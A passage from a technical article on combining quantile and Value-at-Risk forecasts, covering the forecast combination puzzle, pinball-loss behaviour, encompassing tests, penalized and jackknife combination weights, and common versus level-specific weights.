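Estimation error may not be the only explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews others, including sudden changes in the series, which make weights based on the past misleading, and forecasts so weak that the best weights are nearly equal anyway. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests can rarely distinguish two sets of weights. In their simulations, the best weight on one forecast was 0.25, yet a test of equal weights against estimated ones rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000. This is compatible with estimation error, because the extra loss from estimating weights shrinks like 1/n, while the noise in an average loss shrinks only like 1/√n. The extra loss can therefore be substantial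 with 30 observations and almost invisible with 1,000.

Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights together, instead of fitting each model first and the weights afterwards. This removed the puzzle in an example with S&P 500 returns, but the forecaster must be able to refit the models. Large amounts of data can also make elaborate weights worthwhile. Wang and colleagues describe the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. The second most accurate method learned from many series how to weight nine models according to the features of each series.

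Ten models with five years of monthly returns are fairly close to the conditions in which estimation error does the most damage under squared error, while two stable models with years of daily returns are far from them. Quantile weights are harder to estimate in the tail, for the same reason that models are hard to rank there.

### What averaging does to the pinball loss

Bates and Granger's formula is for squared error, and the pinball loss rewards averaging on far fewer days. Plotted against the forecast, the pinball loss is two straight lines that meet at the outcome. This makes it convex, meaning that the loss at a point between two forecasts never lies above the straight line joining their losses. So on any day, for any return r and forecasts q₁ and q₂,

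ρ_τ(r − ½(q₁ + q₂)) ≤ ½ρ_τ(r − q₁) + ½ρ_τ(r − q₂).

The average forecast's loss is never greater than the average of the two models' losses. The same holds for more models and for any nonnegative weights that sum to one. Averaging is therefore at least as good as picking a model at random each day, but it may be worse than using the better model every day.

The average forecast's loss equals the mean of the individual forecasts' losses whenever the return lies outside the range of the forecasts. For example, 1% forecasts of −2.2 and −2.5 have an average of −2.35. If the return is −3, the individual losses are 0.792 and 0.495, and the average forecast's loss is 0.6435, halfway between them. If the return is −2.35, the individual losses are 0.1485 and 0.0015, and the average forecast's loss is zero. Whenever the return falls between the two forecasts, the average forecast's loss is lower than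 the mean of the individual losses by half the distance from the return to the nearer forecast, at any quantile level.

Such days are rare in the tail. If returns are standard normal, about 0.8% fall between tail forecasts of −2.2 and −2.5, or two days in a trading year. Median forecasts of −0.15 and +0.15 are just as far apart, but about 12% of returns fall between them, or 30 days a year. The table shows how much expected pinball loss exceeds that of the true quantile for these two pairs of forecasts and two others the same distance apart.

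| Level and forecasts | Returns in between | Extra loss, each model | Mean of the two | Extra loss, average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%: −2.2 and −2.5 | 0.8% | 0.9% and 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 1%: −2.2 and −1.9 | 1.5% | 0.9% and 12.8% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| 50%: −0.15 and +0.15 | 11.9% | 1.1% and 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 50%: +0.15 and +0.45 | 11.4% | 1.1% and 10.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

When some models' forecasts are too high and others' are too low, averaging them improves accuracy by as large a percentage at the 1% level as at the median. But at the 1% level the whole gain comes from about two days a year, so a forecaster could easily see no gain in several years of data.

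### Misses on opposite sides and on the same side

If the true 1% quantile is −2.33, forecasts of −2.2 and −2.5 miss it on opposite sides, and their average, −2.35, is almost exactly right. Forecasts of −2.2 and −1.9 are both too high, and so is their average, −2.05. The average's loss is lower than the mean of the two forecasts' losses, as it must be, but higher than the loss of the −2.2 forecast alone.

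Because the extra loss is roughly proportional to the square of the miss, the equal average of two models beats the better one when they miss on opposite sides and the larger miss is less than three times the smaller. It cannot beat the better one when both miss on the same side. For example, misses of −0.1 and +0.2 average to +0.05, which is better than both, while misses of −0.05 and +0.3 average to +0.125, which is worse than the first.

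A model's misses, the gaps between its forecasts and the true quantile, also change from day to day. Bates and Granger's formula then applies approximately, with these misses in place of forecast errors. Suppose neither model has a lasting bias, the better model's misses have a root mean square of 0.2 standard deviations and the other's 0.24, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The better model's loss is about 2% above the minimum, and averaging the two forecasts with equal weights reduces this excess to about 1.8%. Averaging therefore helps little when misses are random and moderately correlated, and the large gains come from combining models that are biased in opposite directions.

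The earlier example with t-distributed returns contains both situations. At the 1% level, the normal model forecasts −2.33 and the rival that overstates volatility forecasts −2.91, on opposite sides of the true quantile of −2.65. Their average is −2.62, and its extra loss is below 0.1%, compared with 2.1% for the normal model and 1.0% for the rival. At the 25% level, both forecasts are too extreme, and the average's extra loss of 0.7% is better than the normal model's 1.4% but worse than the rival's 0.2%. At the 5% level, the forecasts are −1.645 and −1.66, so close that averaging them makes almost no difference.

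Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. If every model was fitted to data from calm years, every forecast may be too mild in a crisis. A forecaster can try to correct the average using the average's past errors, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) does for point forecasts by adding, for example, half of the last error. This is harder for a tail quantile, because a single return gives almost no information about whether the forecast was too mild.

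Averaging can also do worse than the better model alone. In the earlier example with normal returns, one 1% forecast was correct and the other was too mild by 0.2. The average is too mild by 0.1, which raises the loss by about 0.5%. Selecting by cross-validation on 1,000 days raises it by about 0.4% on average, so the two methods are nearly tied. With only 250 days, cross-validation picks the right model about two-thirds of the time, and averaging is slightly better. At the median with 1,000 days, averaging still raises the loss by 0.5%, while selection raises it by only about 0.02%. Selection is therefore far better where data are plentiful if one model is right. If the two models miss on opposite sides by similar amounts, averaging is better at every level, however much data there is.

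### Selecting against mixing in theory

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) prove in *Learning by mirror averaging* that selection has a general disadvantage under squared error. In their hardest cases, with M candidates and n independent observations, one candidate is better than all the others by an amount proportional to √(log M/n), which is too small to identify it reliably. Any rule that picks a single candidate therefore has, in at least one of these cases, an expected loss that exceeds the best candidate's by at least a constant times √(log M/n).

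A mixture can keep this excess below a constant times (log M)/n. With 10 candidates and 1,000 observations, the two rates are 0.048 and 0.0023, before the constants. Juditsky and colleagues weight each candidate in proportion to exp(−L/β), where L is its total loss so far and β controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. They recompute the weights after each observation and combine the candidates using each one's average weight.

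Mixing has this advantage because squared error is curved. If forecasts a and b have weights w and 1 − w, the mixture's squared error is lower than the weighted average of their squared errors by exactly w(1 − w)(a − b)², whatever the outcome. This reduction helps offset the loss from not knowing which forecast is better. Selecting a single forecast sets w to 0 or 1, which makes the reduction zero.

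The proof of the faster rate requires a loss that curves enough everywhere. Strong convexity is sufficient. It means that the loss at a weighted average of two forecasts is below the weighted average of their losses by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the forecasts. Juditsky and colleagues use a related condition, that exp(−loss/β) is a concave function of the weights. The pinball loss meets neither condition, because it is a straight line on each side of the outcome.

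*Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) notes that no method can achieve a rate of 1/n for every convex loss, and that the best possible rate for a linear loss is √(log M/n), where M is the number of candidates and n the number of observations. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* lists absolute error, and with it the pinball loss at the median, among the losses that are "not enough convex" for the faster rate. For such losses, mixing may have no advantage in the worst case. *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* shows that for the hinge loss, which is used in classification, choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss achieves the same rate as mixing. *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* explains that the hinge loss is linear over the whole range of allowed forecasts, so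 no mixture can beat the best candidate. The pinball loss at the 1% level is also nearly linear over the range of the forecasts, because almost every return lies outside that range.

A weaker result does hold for the pinball loss when the forecasts are bounded. Juditsky and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for convex losses that change at a limited rate as the weights change. It shows that a mixture comes within a constant times √(log M/n) of the best weighted average of the candidates. A selector can at best match the best single candidate, which the best weighted average beats when models miss on opposite sides.

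These worst-case rates may also be too pessimistic for returns. A single day's pinball loss has no curvature except at the outcome, but the expected loss curves smoothly around the true quantile if returns have a smooth density. If the loss differences are not too noisy, choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss can achieve faster rates, as *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) explains and as in van der Vaart and colleagues' bound for absolute error. Juditsky and colleagues' theorem therefore does not show that selecting quantile forecasts is worse than mixing them. The direction of the misses is a stronger argument against selection.

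### How weak predictors favour averaging

Peng and Yang (2022) studied how much the best average improves on the best single model when the best weights and the best model are known. They compared nested regressions, each adding one predictor to the last, again under squared error. If the importance of successive predictors declines slowly, averaging reduces the error by a fraction that does not vanish as the sample grows. If it declines quickly, the best average and the best single model are equally good in large samples.

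*Model Selection and Averaging* (Guangyuan Cui and Yang, 2026) traces the gain from averaging to predictors whose squared effect is close to σ²/n, the error that comes from estimating one coefficient. If a predictor's squared effect is exactly σ²/n, leaving it out adds σ²/n to the error through bias, and including it adds the same amount through estimation. Averaging the two models equally halves the predictor's coefficient, which adds a quarter of σ²/n through bias and a quarter through estimation, for a total of half the error from either model alone. Averaging gains almost nothing from a strong predictor, whose coefficient should stay nearly whole, or from a very weak one, whose coefficient should shrink nearly to zero.

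The overall gain from averaging depends on how much of the error comes from these borderline predictors. If they account for nearly all of it, averaging cuts the error by about 50%, the largest possible reduction when the predictors enter in order of importance. With equal numbers of strong and borderline predictors, averaging cuts the error by about 25%. If many very weak predictors account for most of the error, the gain disappears.

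Predictors of monthly returns are usually weak enough for this to matter. With 120 months of data, a borderline predictor explains about 0.8% of the variance of returns. The forecaster can't tell whether such a predictor belongs in the model, so including it at half strength is a sensible compromise. This may partly explain why Zhao's combination of small regressions beat the single large one.

Averaging can help more when the models are not nested, because each may include something useful that the others leave out. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* compares a new averaging method with six selection methods on 32 data sets, and averaging had the lowest mean squared error on 26. The improvement was clearest with many predictors, where the median reduction was 7.5% relative to LASSO and at least 13.7% relative to the other five. These regressions were scored by squared error, and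 the theorems behind them use exact formulas for bias and variance under that score, so neither the 50% limit nor the other figures apply directly to the pinball loss. Shrinking a doubtful coefficient still makes sense for a quantile regression.

### Letting instability decide

Yuan and Yang (2005) proposed checking how stable model selection is before deciding whether to average. They add a little random noise to the data, repeat the selection and measure how much the estimate changes. They average the models if it changes a lot and select one if it hardly changes. Earlier simulations by Yang had linked the benefits of averaging to uncertainty about which model to choose.

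The forecaster could repeat the selection at each quantile level, leaving out one year at a time, and measure how far the selected forecast moves. That distance matters, not how often the selected model changes. At the 5% level in the t-distribution example, the selected model might change repeatedly, but the forecast would move by only 0.01 and averaging would achieve nothing. At the 1% level, the forecast would jump between −2.33 and −2.91, and averaging would help a great deal. However, an unstable selection does not guarantee that the models miss in opposite directions. The selection is also unstable when two models are too mild by the same amount on average but on different days, and averaging them leaves their shared bias in place.

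Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) found a similar practical reason to combine forecasts, using the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. With hindsight, the best single method was on average as accurate as the best combination. Since forecasters have to choose in advance, they also tested a simple rule that selected a method or a combination based on its past performance. The combinations it selected were significantly more accurate than the single methods it selected, and their accuracy varied less. Hibon and Evgeniou concluded that combining lowers risk, because choosing a poor combination does less harm than choosing a poor single method. Their evidence concerns point forecasts, and combining offers less protection at the 1% quantile if all the candidate forecasts underestimate losses.

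## Estimating combination weights at one quantile level

Equal weights do not depend on the models' past accuracy, and selection puts all the weight on one model. A forecaster can instead estimate a weight for each model from past returns, using only the pinball loss at the quantile level of interest. Four years of daily returns are enough to estimate the weights tolerably well at the median but barely determine them at the 1% level. Much of the literature is about how to deal with this problem.

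### Regressing returns on the forecasts

The basic method treats the models' quantile forecasts as the predictors in a quantile regression. With M models, the combined forecast for day t is

θ₀ + θ₁q₁,ₜ + … + θ_M q_M,ₜ,

and the forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimise the average pinball loss at level τ over past days. A thesis by Koomen traces the idea to two 1989 papers, one by Granger and one by Granger, White and Kamstra. Taylor and Bunn took it further in 1998. As in cross-validation, the regression should use forecasts from models that were not fitted to the returns in question.

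The intercept θ₀ corrects a bias that all the models share. Choosing it to minimise the pinball loss puts almost exactly a share τ of the returns used for fitting below the combined forecast, however poor the models are. This exceedance rate may not hold on later days.

An intercept moves the forecast by the same amount every day, so it can't fully correct a bias that grows with volatility. In the earlier example with t-distributed returns, the normal model put the 1% quantile at −2.33 standard deviations when it was at −2.65. The forecast is therefore too high by 0.32 percentage points when volatility is 1%, and by 0.97 when volatility is 3%. A weight of 1.14 on the model corrects both errors, so in such cases the weights should sum to more than one.

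Many forecasters nevertheless require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, often without an intercept. The combination then stays between the lowest and highest forecasts, and its loss never exceeds the weighted average of the models' losses. The restriction also rules out large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel. But the combination keeps any bias the models share. If three models forecast −2.9%, −2.7% and −2.2% and the true quantile is −3.1%, no such weights can produce it. Adding an intercept would correct a constant bias but not a proportional one.

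### How precisely the data determine a weight

Suppose a forecaster combines two forecasts with weights w and 1 − w and no intercept. If returns are independent and have density f(q) at the quantile, the large-sample theory of quantile regression gives the estimate of w a standard error of about

√(τ(1−τ)) / (f(q) · d · √n),

where n is the number of days and d is the root mean square difference between the two forecasts. The table applies this to 1,000 days of standard normal returns. The last column shows how much estimating the weight adds to the expected pinball loss.

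| Level | Standard error of w, d = 0.3 | Standard error of w, d = 0.1 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.70% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.08% |

At the 1% level, even when the forecasts differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval extends almost 0.8 on either side of the estimated weight, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with using either model alone.

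The extra loss is τ(1−τ)/(2n·f(q)), which does not depend on d. When the forecasts are close together, the weight is harder to estimate, but an error in it moves the combined forecast less, and the two effects cancel. At the 1% level, the 0.70% extra loss is about the same as the loss from a miss of 0.12 standard deviations. Estimating the weight is therefore worthwhile only if the equal average misses by more than that and better weights would remove the miss. At the median, the threshold is 0.04 standard deviations.

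Each additional coefficient adds about the same amount to the loss. Eighteen coefficients, one for each of 17 models plus an intercept, would add roughly 1.4% at the median and more than 12% at the 1% level, although the approximation is crude that far into the tail.

### Testing whether to choose or combine

The same regression can help a forecaster decide whether to combine at all. One forecast encompasses another at level τ if no linear combination of the two has a lower expected pinball loss than the first forecast alone. The forecaster should then use only the first forecast at that level. Giacomini and Komunjer (2005) developed a test for this in *Evaluation and combination of conditional quantile forecasts* and applied it to four popular Value-at-Risk models.

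For two forecasts, the regression has an intercept θ₀ and coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ on the first and second forecasts. *Penalized Averaging of Quantile Forecasts from GARCH Models with Many Exogenous Predictors* (De Gooijer, 2022) sets out two hypotheses about the best values of (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂). They are (0, 1, 0) if the first forecast encompasses the second, and (0, 0, 1) if the second encompasses the first. For each hypothesis, the forecaster computes a Wald statistic, which measures how far the estimated coefficients lie from the hypothesised ones relative to their sampling error. In large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the forecaster rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 7.81.

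| "First encompasses second" | "Second encompasses first" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Rejected | Use the first forecast |
| Rejected | Survives | Use the second forecast |
| Rejected | Rejected | Combine |
| Survives | Survives | The data cannot separate them |

Giacomini and Komunjer's test evaluates each forecast as the forecaster produced it, with coefficients estimated from limited data. A correct model with many coefficients can therefore fail to encompass a simpler one that is wrong but more stable. The test is also conditional, meaning it uses the expected loss given what the forecaster knew at the time instead of the average loss over all days.

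Rejecting both hypotheses does not always mean that both forecasts are useful. The normal model in the t-distribution example needs a weight of 1.14, so with enough data the test will reject (0, 1, 0) even if the other forecast is worthless. The test would also reject the hypothesis for the other forecast, and a forecaster following the table would combine the two when she only needs to rescale the normal model. Testing only whether θ₂ is zero avoids this mistake.

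The opposite mistake is to read too much into a failure to reject a hypothesis. De Gooijer simulated returns and compared a "hybrid" combination with five other methods, using 100 test forecasts in each simulated series. Each comparison tested two hypotheses: that the hybrid encompassed the other method, and that the other method encompassed the hybrid. At the 90% and 95% quantile levels, the tests on average rejected both at the 5% significance level. For one-step-ahead forecasts at the 5% and 10% quantile levels, they rejected neither at the 1% significance level. De Gooijer concluded that the hybrid encompassed the other methods there, but the tests had not rejected the reverse either. A lack of data is the more likely explanation, because only about five outcomes in each series fell below the 5% forecasts.

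Fuertes and Olmo (2013) extended the test to any finite number of models. They regressed returns on all the forecasts together, which gives a combination with correct coverage by construction, and then tested whether one model should get all the weight. They applied this to Value-at-Risk for equity, currency, bond and commodity trading desks, combining models based on daily returns with models based on five-minute prices. The case for combining the two kinds of model was strongest in the extreme tails. Hua and Manzan's main measure of realised volatility did not improve on GARCH at the 1% level for the S&P 500, but the two findings are compatible because a forecast can add information to another without being better on its own.

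Other applications suggest that the benefit of combining depends on the asset. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2019) built similar tests for expected shortfall, which they score jointly with Value-at-Risk. Combinations outperformed single models in many of their comparisons for IBM stock but in fewer for the S&P 500 and the German DAX index. They suggest that indices gain less from combining because they are already diversified. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because the gain depends on how the models' errors are related, not on how many stocks the index holds. Single stocks may have more unusual returns, over which models disagree.

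### Why nearly identical forecasts give unstable weights

Different models of the same returns often give almost interchangeable forecasts. Bayer (2017), in *Combining Value-at-Risk Forecasts Using Penalized Quantile Regression*, found correlations between models' forecasts that sometimes exceeded 99%. When two forecasts are this highly correlated, the data determine the sum of their weights fairly well but provide little information about how to divide it. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit about as well as 3 and −2, so the choice between them depends on a few unusual days.

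Bayer argues that the resulting variance in the weights raises the expected loss of the combination. He shows this for squared error and expects a similar result for the pinball loss. But the extra loss in the table above did not depend on how close the forecasts were to each other. If future days resemble past ones, unstable weights on near-identical forecasts add little loss beyond what estimating that many coefficients usually adds.

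Estimated weights can be dangerous when the models' forecasts diverge. Suppose two models usually forecast about −2.3% and −2.4% for the 1% quantile, and the estimated weights are 3 and −2. The combined forecast is −2.1%, which is close to both. In a crisis the models forecast −5% and −7%, and the same weights give −1%. The combined forecast now implies a smaller loss than before, even though both models forecast much larger ones. Equal weights would have given −6%.

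### Shrinking the weights

Bayer's remedy is to add a penalty for large weights to the average pinball loss:

λ × [δ Σ|θₘ| + (1 − δ) Σθₘ²/2].

With δ = 1 this is the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. With δ = 0 it is ridge regression, which keeps every model and pulls the weights of similar forecasts towards each other. The elastic net mixes the two, and Bayer used δ = 0.5. The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary quantile regression. As λ grows without limit, every weight goes to zero, leaving only the intercept, which is not penalized. The forecast is then the historical quantile of returns.

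Bayer tested these methods on one-day 1% forecasts for 30 Dow Jones stocks over 2,014 days from 2007 to 2014. The 17 candidate models included historical simulation, four versions of CAViaR and nine GARCH-type models. He re-estimated the weights every day using all forecasts since January 2000. At the start of the test period, ordinary quantile regression had to estimate 18 coefficients from about 1,760 days of forecasts, with only about 18 expected exceedances.

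Bayer chose λ by rolling-origin validation, by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises the number of non-zero weights, and by a rule of thumb that uses the strongest penalty for which the absolute weights sum to no more than 0.8. BIC shrank the lasso's weights too little, and the resulting forecasts failed tests almost as often as those from ordinary quantile regression. The rule of thumb did best, but it had an advantage because Bayer picked 0.8 after seeing which sums validation tended to produce, and picked the expanding window by comparing losses over the test period itself. Limits between 0.75 and 1 gave similar results.

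The main backtest was Engle and Manganelli's test of whether exceedances are predictable. Ordinary quantile regression failed it for more stocks than any other method. The lasso and elastic net with the 0.8 rule each had only one p-value below 10% across the 30 stocks, and it was above 1%. In the volatile years from 2007 to 2010, all but one of the single models failed at the 1% significance level for at least five stocks, while these two combinations never did.

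The results are less favorable when judged by forecast losses. Bayer computed a model confidence set for each stock. The table shows each method's average p-value over the 30 stocks, with a higher value meaning weaker evidence for excluding the method from the set. EGARCH is a GARCH-type model that responds differently to positive and negative returns, and the "single best" method uses whichever model has the lowest past loss each day.

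| Method | 2007–2014 | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGARCH with t errors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Single best so far | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Equal average | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary quantile regression | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative weights summing to one, with intercept | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Ridge, 0.8 rule | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Elastic net, 0.8 rule | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
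| Lasso, 0.8 rule | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Bayer concludes that complex methods are worthwhile when combining Value-at-Risk forecasts, and that he did not find the forecast combination puzzle. The results support this for coverage, and for losses in the crisis years. Over the whole period, the lasso did only slightly better than the equal average, and in the calm years it did much worse. One of the 17 candidate models did better overall than every combination, but picking the model with the lowest past loss would have done worse than averaging.

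Part of the improvement in coverage probably came from the intercept. Combinations without one, including the equal average, tended to have exceedances on more than 1% of days, whereas the exceedance rates of the penalised regressions were centred on 1%. An equal average with an estimated intercept would have been a useful comparison. Ridge was the closest to this, with nearly all its weights between 0 and 0.1. In the published version (Bayer, 2018), the advantage of penalised regressions was clearest in the 2007–2008 crisis.

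The lasso and elastic net combined at most about six models on average, and one model often dominated. They frequently selected RiskMetrics, which computes volatility as a weighted average of past squared returns with preset weights, even though its own forecasts failed many backtests. Bayer suggests that RiskMetrics stabilises the combination because it has no coefficients to estimate.

De Gooijer found larger gains over equal weights with monthly data. He forecast the excess return of the S&P 500 using 14 economic predictors, each supplying its own quantile forecasts, and tested the methods on 624 months. One month ahead, lasso weights reduced the pinball loss by 12% at the 5% level and 19% at the 95% level relative to equal weights. The hybrid combination, which added nonparametric forecasts, reduced it by 23% and 25%. But a single penalised quantile regression on the predictors reduced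 it by 24% and 28%, so combining forecasts was not necessary for the gain. Reductions this large suggest that the equal average was a weak benchmark, because taking full account of volatility lowered the loss by only 22% in the earlier example of calm and stormy days.

### Weights from leave-one-out forecasts

Lu and Su (2015) choose weights by cross-validation, in a method known as jackknife model averaging. For each observation t, they refit every model without it and forecast its quantile. They then choose the weights that minimise

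(1/n) Σₜ ρ_τ(rₜ − Σₘ wₘ q̃ₘ,ₜ),

where q̃ₘ,ₜ is model m's leave-one-out forecast, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Standard linear programming software can solve this. Selection by cross-validation is the special case in which one weight must equal 1 and the others 0. The best weighted average can therefore never have a higher cross-validated loss than the selected model, which again says nothing about later returns.

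Wang and Zou (2019) explain in *Jackknife Model Averaging for Composite Quantile Regression* that Lu and Su proved these weights are asymptotically optimal. This guarantee has the same weakness as Lee and Shin's, because the losses it compares include the part that no forecast can avoid. In Lee and Shin's comparison, jackknife weights beat the historical quantile at the 5% level only with the two longer training windows. For daily returns, a forecaster can avoid training on later data by replacing the leave-one-out forecasts with those the models made at the time.

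The estimated weights are usually zero for most models and can change abruptly between neighbouring quantile levels. Both happen because the pinball loss is piecewise linear. If five models have positive weights, the combined forecast generally equals the observed outcome exactly in four cases. The weights depend heavily on those four outcomes, and a small change in the quantile level can replace them with a different set.

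In *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions*, Phella (2020) combined 57 models of UK economic growth, built from different subsets of an intercept and five predictors. She estimated their weights from half of a sample of 109 quarters, which gave her slightly fewer quarters than models. The jackknife weight on the model with all the predictors was 0 at the 10% level, 0.992 at 20%, 0.785 at 60% and 0.248 at 90%.

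The forecast changes less than these jumps suggest, because the weight was moving between similar models. At the 10% level, a model that leaves out one predictor from the full model got a weight of 0.522, and a model that leaves out two got 0.443. A second method, which penalises the average number of coefficients, also produced erratic weights. It gave the model with two lags of growth and no intercept a weight of 0.624 at the 30% level, 0.157 at 40% and 0.536 at 50%.

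Despite their erratic weights, both methods forecast growth with lower pinball losses than equal weights at most levels in the second half of the sample. For inflation, however, a quantile regression on the previous quarter's inflation alone beat every average. That regression was one of the 57 candidates, so either method could have given it a weight of 1, but neither did.

### Updating the weights after each return

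Shan and Yang (2009) set the weights without optimisation. Every model starts with the same weight. After each return, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by exp(−φ × its pinball loss that day) and rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights are thus proportional to exp(−φ × total past loss), much like those in Juditsky and colleagues' mirror averaging. They change gradually, never become negative and are quick to compute.

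The weights depend heavily on φ, and the right value of φ depends on the units of the returns. In the invented table, GARCH and CAViaR had average losses of 0.031 and 0.034 percentage points at the 1% level. At those averages, their total losses differ by 3 after 1,000 days. With φ = 1, GARCH's weight is then e³, or about 20, times CAViaR's, so the weights are 95% and 5%. If the forecaster writes returns as fractions, so that 1% is 0.01, and keeps φ = 1, the total losses differ by only 0.03 and the weights are 51% and 49%.

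Bayer used φ = 1 and defined returns as fractions. If he applied the rule to returns in that form, the weights would have stayed almost equal. That would explain why the method's average p-values (0.84 overall, 0.74 in the crisis and 0.83 afterwards) are nearly identical to those of the equal average. His results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works with a larger φ.

### Simpler rules

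Inverse-loss weights are proportional to 1 divided by each model's average past loss. At the 1% level in the invented table, this gives GARCH a weight of 0.37, CAViaR 0.34 and the linear quantile regression 0.29. The combined forecast is −2.63%, compared with −2.60% for the equal average. The weights are close to equal because even a perfect forecast has a substantial loss, so the models' losses rarely differ much in relative terms. In Bayer's study, inverse-loss weights did slightly worse than equal weights, with an average p-value of 0.77 compared with 0.84.

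Weighting by rank can give models very different weights even if their losses are almost the same. If the weights are proportional to 1 divided by each model's rank, the best of 17 models gets 29% of the weight and the worst gets under 2%. A trimmed mean instead averages only the models with the lowest past losses. Bayer averaged the best four of the 17, and this average failed more backtests than the average of all 17. Ranking by past loss is unreliable at the 1% level, so trimming can easily remove a good model and keep a lucky one.

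The median of the forecasts needs no past losses, and it protects against a model that breaks down. If the models forecast −2.9%, −2.7% and −2.2%, the median is −2.7%. If an error turns the last forecast into −12%, the average drops to −5.9% but the median only to −2.9%. The median offers no protection when most of the models are wrong in the same direction. McAleer and colleagues have also tried other percentiles of the forecasts, aiming to minimise the capital regulators require. A low percentile gives a more cautious forecast than the median, which may suit a bank that wants to avoid exceedances, but it is no longer an attempt to forecast the quantile itself.

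## The same weights at every level or different ones

With separate weights at each quantile level, each model can get more weight at the levels where it forecasts best. Using the same weights at every level rules this out but leaves far fewer weights to estimate.

### From 6 weights to 58,806

Fakoor and colleagues describe three increasingly flexible schemes. The table shows the number of weights in each for their case of six models that all forecast the 99 levels from 1% to 99%.

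| Scheme | What has its own weight | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (common weights) | Each model | 6 |
| Medium (level-specific weights) | Each model at each level | 6 × 99 = 594 |
| Fine | Each model's forecast at each level, for each level of the combination | 6 × 99 × 99 = 58,806 |

Each set of weights sums to one, so slightly fewer are free to vary: 5, 495 and 58,707.

A medium combination forecasts the 5% quantile from the models' 5% forecasts alone. A fine combination can also use their forecasts at other levels, which helps when a model's forecast for one level is really the quantile at another. In the example with t-distributed returns, the normal model's 5% forecast of −1.645 is too extreme, and the true quantile of −1.51 lies between the model's 6% and 7% forecasts. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on those two forecasts give −1.51. This doesn't work at the 1% level, because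 the true quantile there is more extreme than all 99 of the normal model's forecasts.

All three schemes also have a "local" version, in which a neural network sets the weights based on the values of the predictors. A local scheme could, for example, give GARCH more weight when the market is volatile.

For common and level-specific weights, the forecaster minimises the total pinball loss on held-out data,

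Σₜ Σ_τ ρ_τ(rₜ − Σₘ wₘ(τ) qₘ,ₜ(τ)).

When each level has its own weights, minimising the sum of losses across levels is the same as minimising the loss at each level separately. Common weights depend mostly on losses near the centre of the distribution, because losses at the median are about 15 times those at the 1% level. A bank that cares only about Value-at-Risk could sum just the losses at low levels.

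### What common weights do to the shape

If every candidate has the location-scale form μₘ + σₘq(τ), with the same q(τ), a combination with common weights is

Σₘ wₘμₘ + (Σₘ wₘσₘ) × q(τ),

which has the same form. Ten normal GARCH models therefore combine into another normal distribution, whatever their weights. Fakoor and colleagues point out that this is desirable if the outcome really is normal, and a problem if normality is only a working assumption. With level-specific weights, the forecaster can give a high-volatility model more weight at 1% than at 25%, and so build a fat tail out of normal forecasts.

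Common weights can achieve more when the candidates have different shapes, but the best weight may still vary a lot by level. In the t-distribution example, a normal model had the right variance, while its rival had the right shape but overstated volatility by 10%. With weights between 0 and 1, the best weight on the rival is 1 at the 25% level, 0 at 5%, 0.02 at 2.5% and 0.55 at 1%. These are the true best weights, so none of the variation comes from estimation error.

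The common weight on the rival that minimises the total loss over these four levels is 0.84. It gives a 1% forecast of −2.82, while the true quantile is −2.65. Even so, using the best separate weight at each level would lower the total loss by only about 0.2%, before accounting for error in estimating those weights.

### Averaging probabilities instead

A forecaster can also combine whole distributions by averaging their probabilities. For each possible return r, the forecaster averages the models' values of F(r), then finds the return at which the average equals τ. The table compares this with averaging quantiles for two normal models with mean zero and standard deviations of 1% and 3%. Both averages use equal weights. The last column shows the weight on the 3% model that would make a quantile average match the probability average at each level.

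| Level | 1% model | 3% model | Quantile average | Probability average | Matching weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.67% | −2.02% | −1.35% | −1.08% | 0.30 |
| 5% | −1.64% | −4.93% | −3.29% | −3.85% | 0.67 |
| 1% | −2.33% | −6.98% | −4.65% | −6.16% | 0.82 |

The quantile average is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. The probability average has a standard deviation of 2.24%, a sharper peak and much fatter tails. Fakoor and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler with showing that, under the same weights, the two averages always have the same mean and the quantile average never has the larger variance. They add that a narrower distribution is better only if it is still calibrated.

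Which average is better depends on why the models disagree. If each model is right on half the days and nobody can tell which days, the probability average is exactly correct, and returns fall below the quantile average's 1% forecast on 3% of days. If volatility is 2% every day and one model's estimate is too high and the other's too low by the same amount, the quantile average is exactly correct, and returns fall below the probability average's 1% forecast on only 0.1% of days. Two GARCH models of the same prices probably disagree mostly because of errors in estimating volatility, so averaging their quantiles is likely the better choice. Averaging probabilities makes more sense when the models represent different states of the market.

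Thin tails are a general feature of quantile averages. If f is the density of the combination at its τ quantile, and fₘ is each model's density at its own τ quantile, then

1/f = Σₘ wₘ/fₘ.

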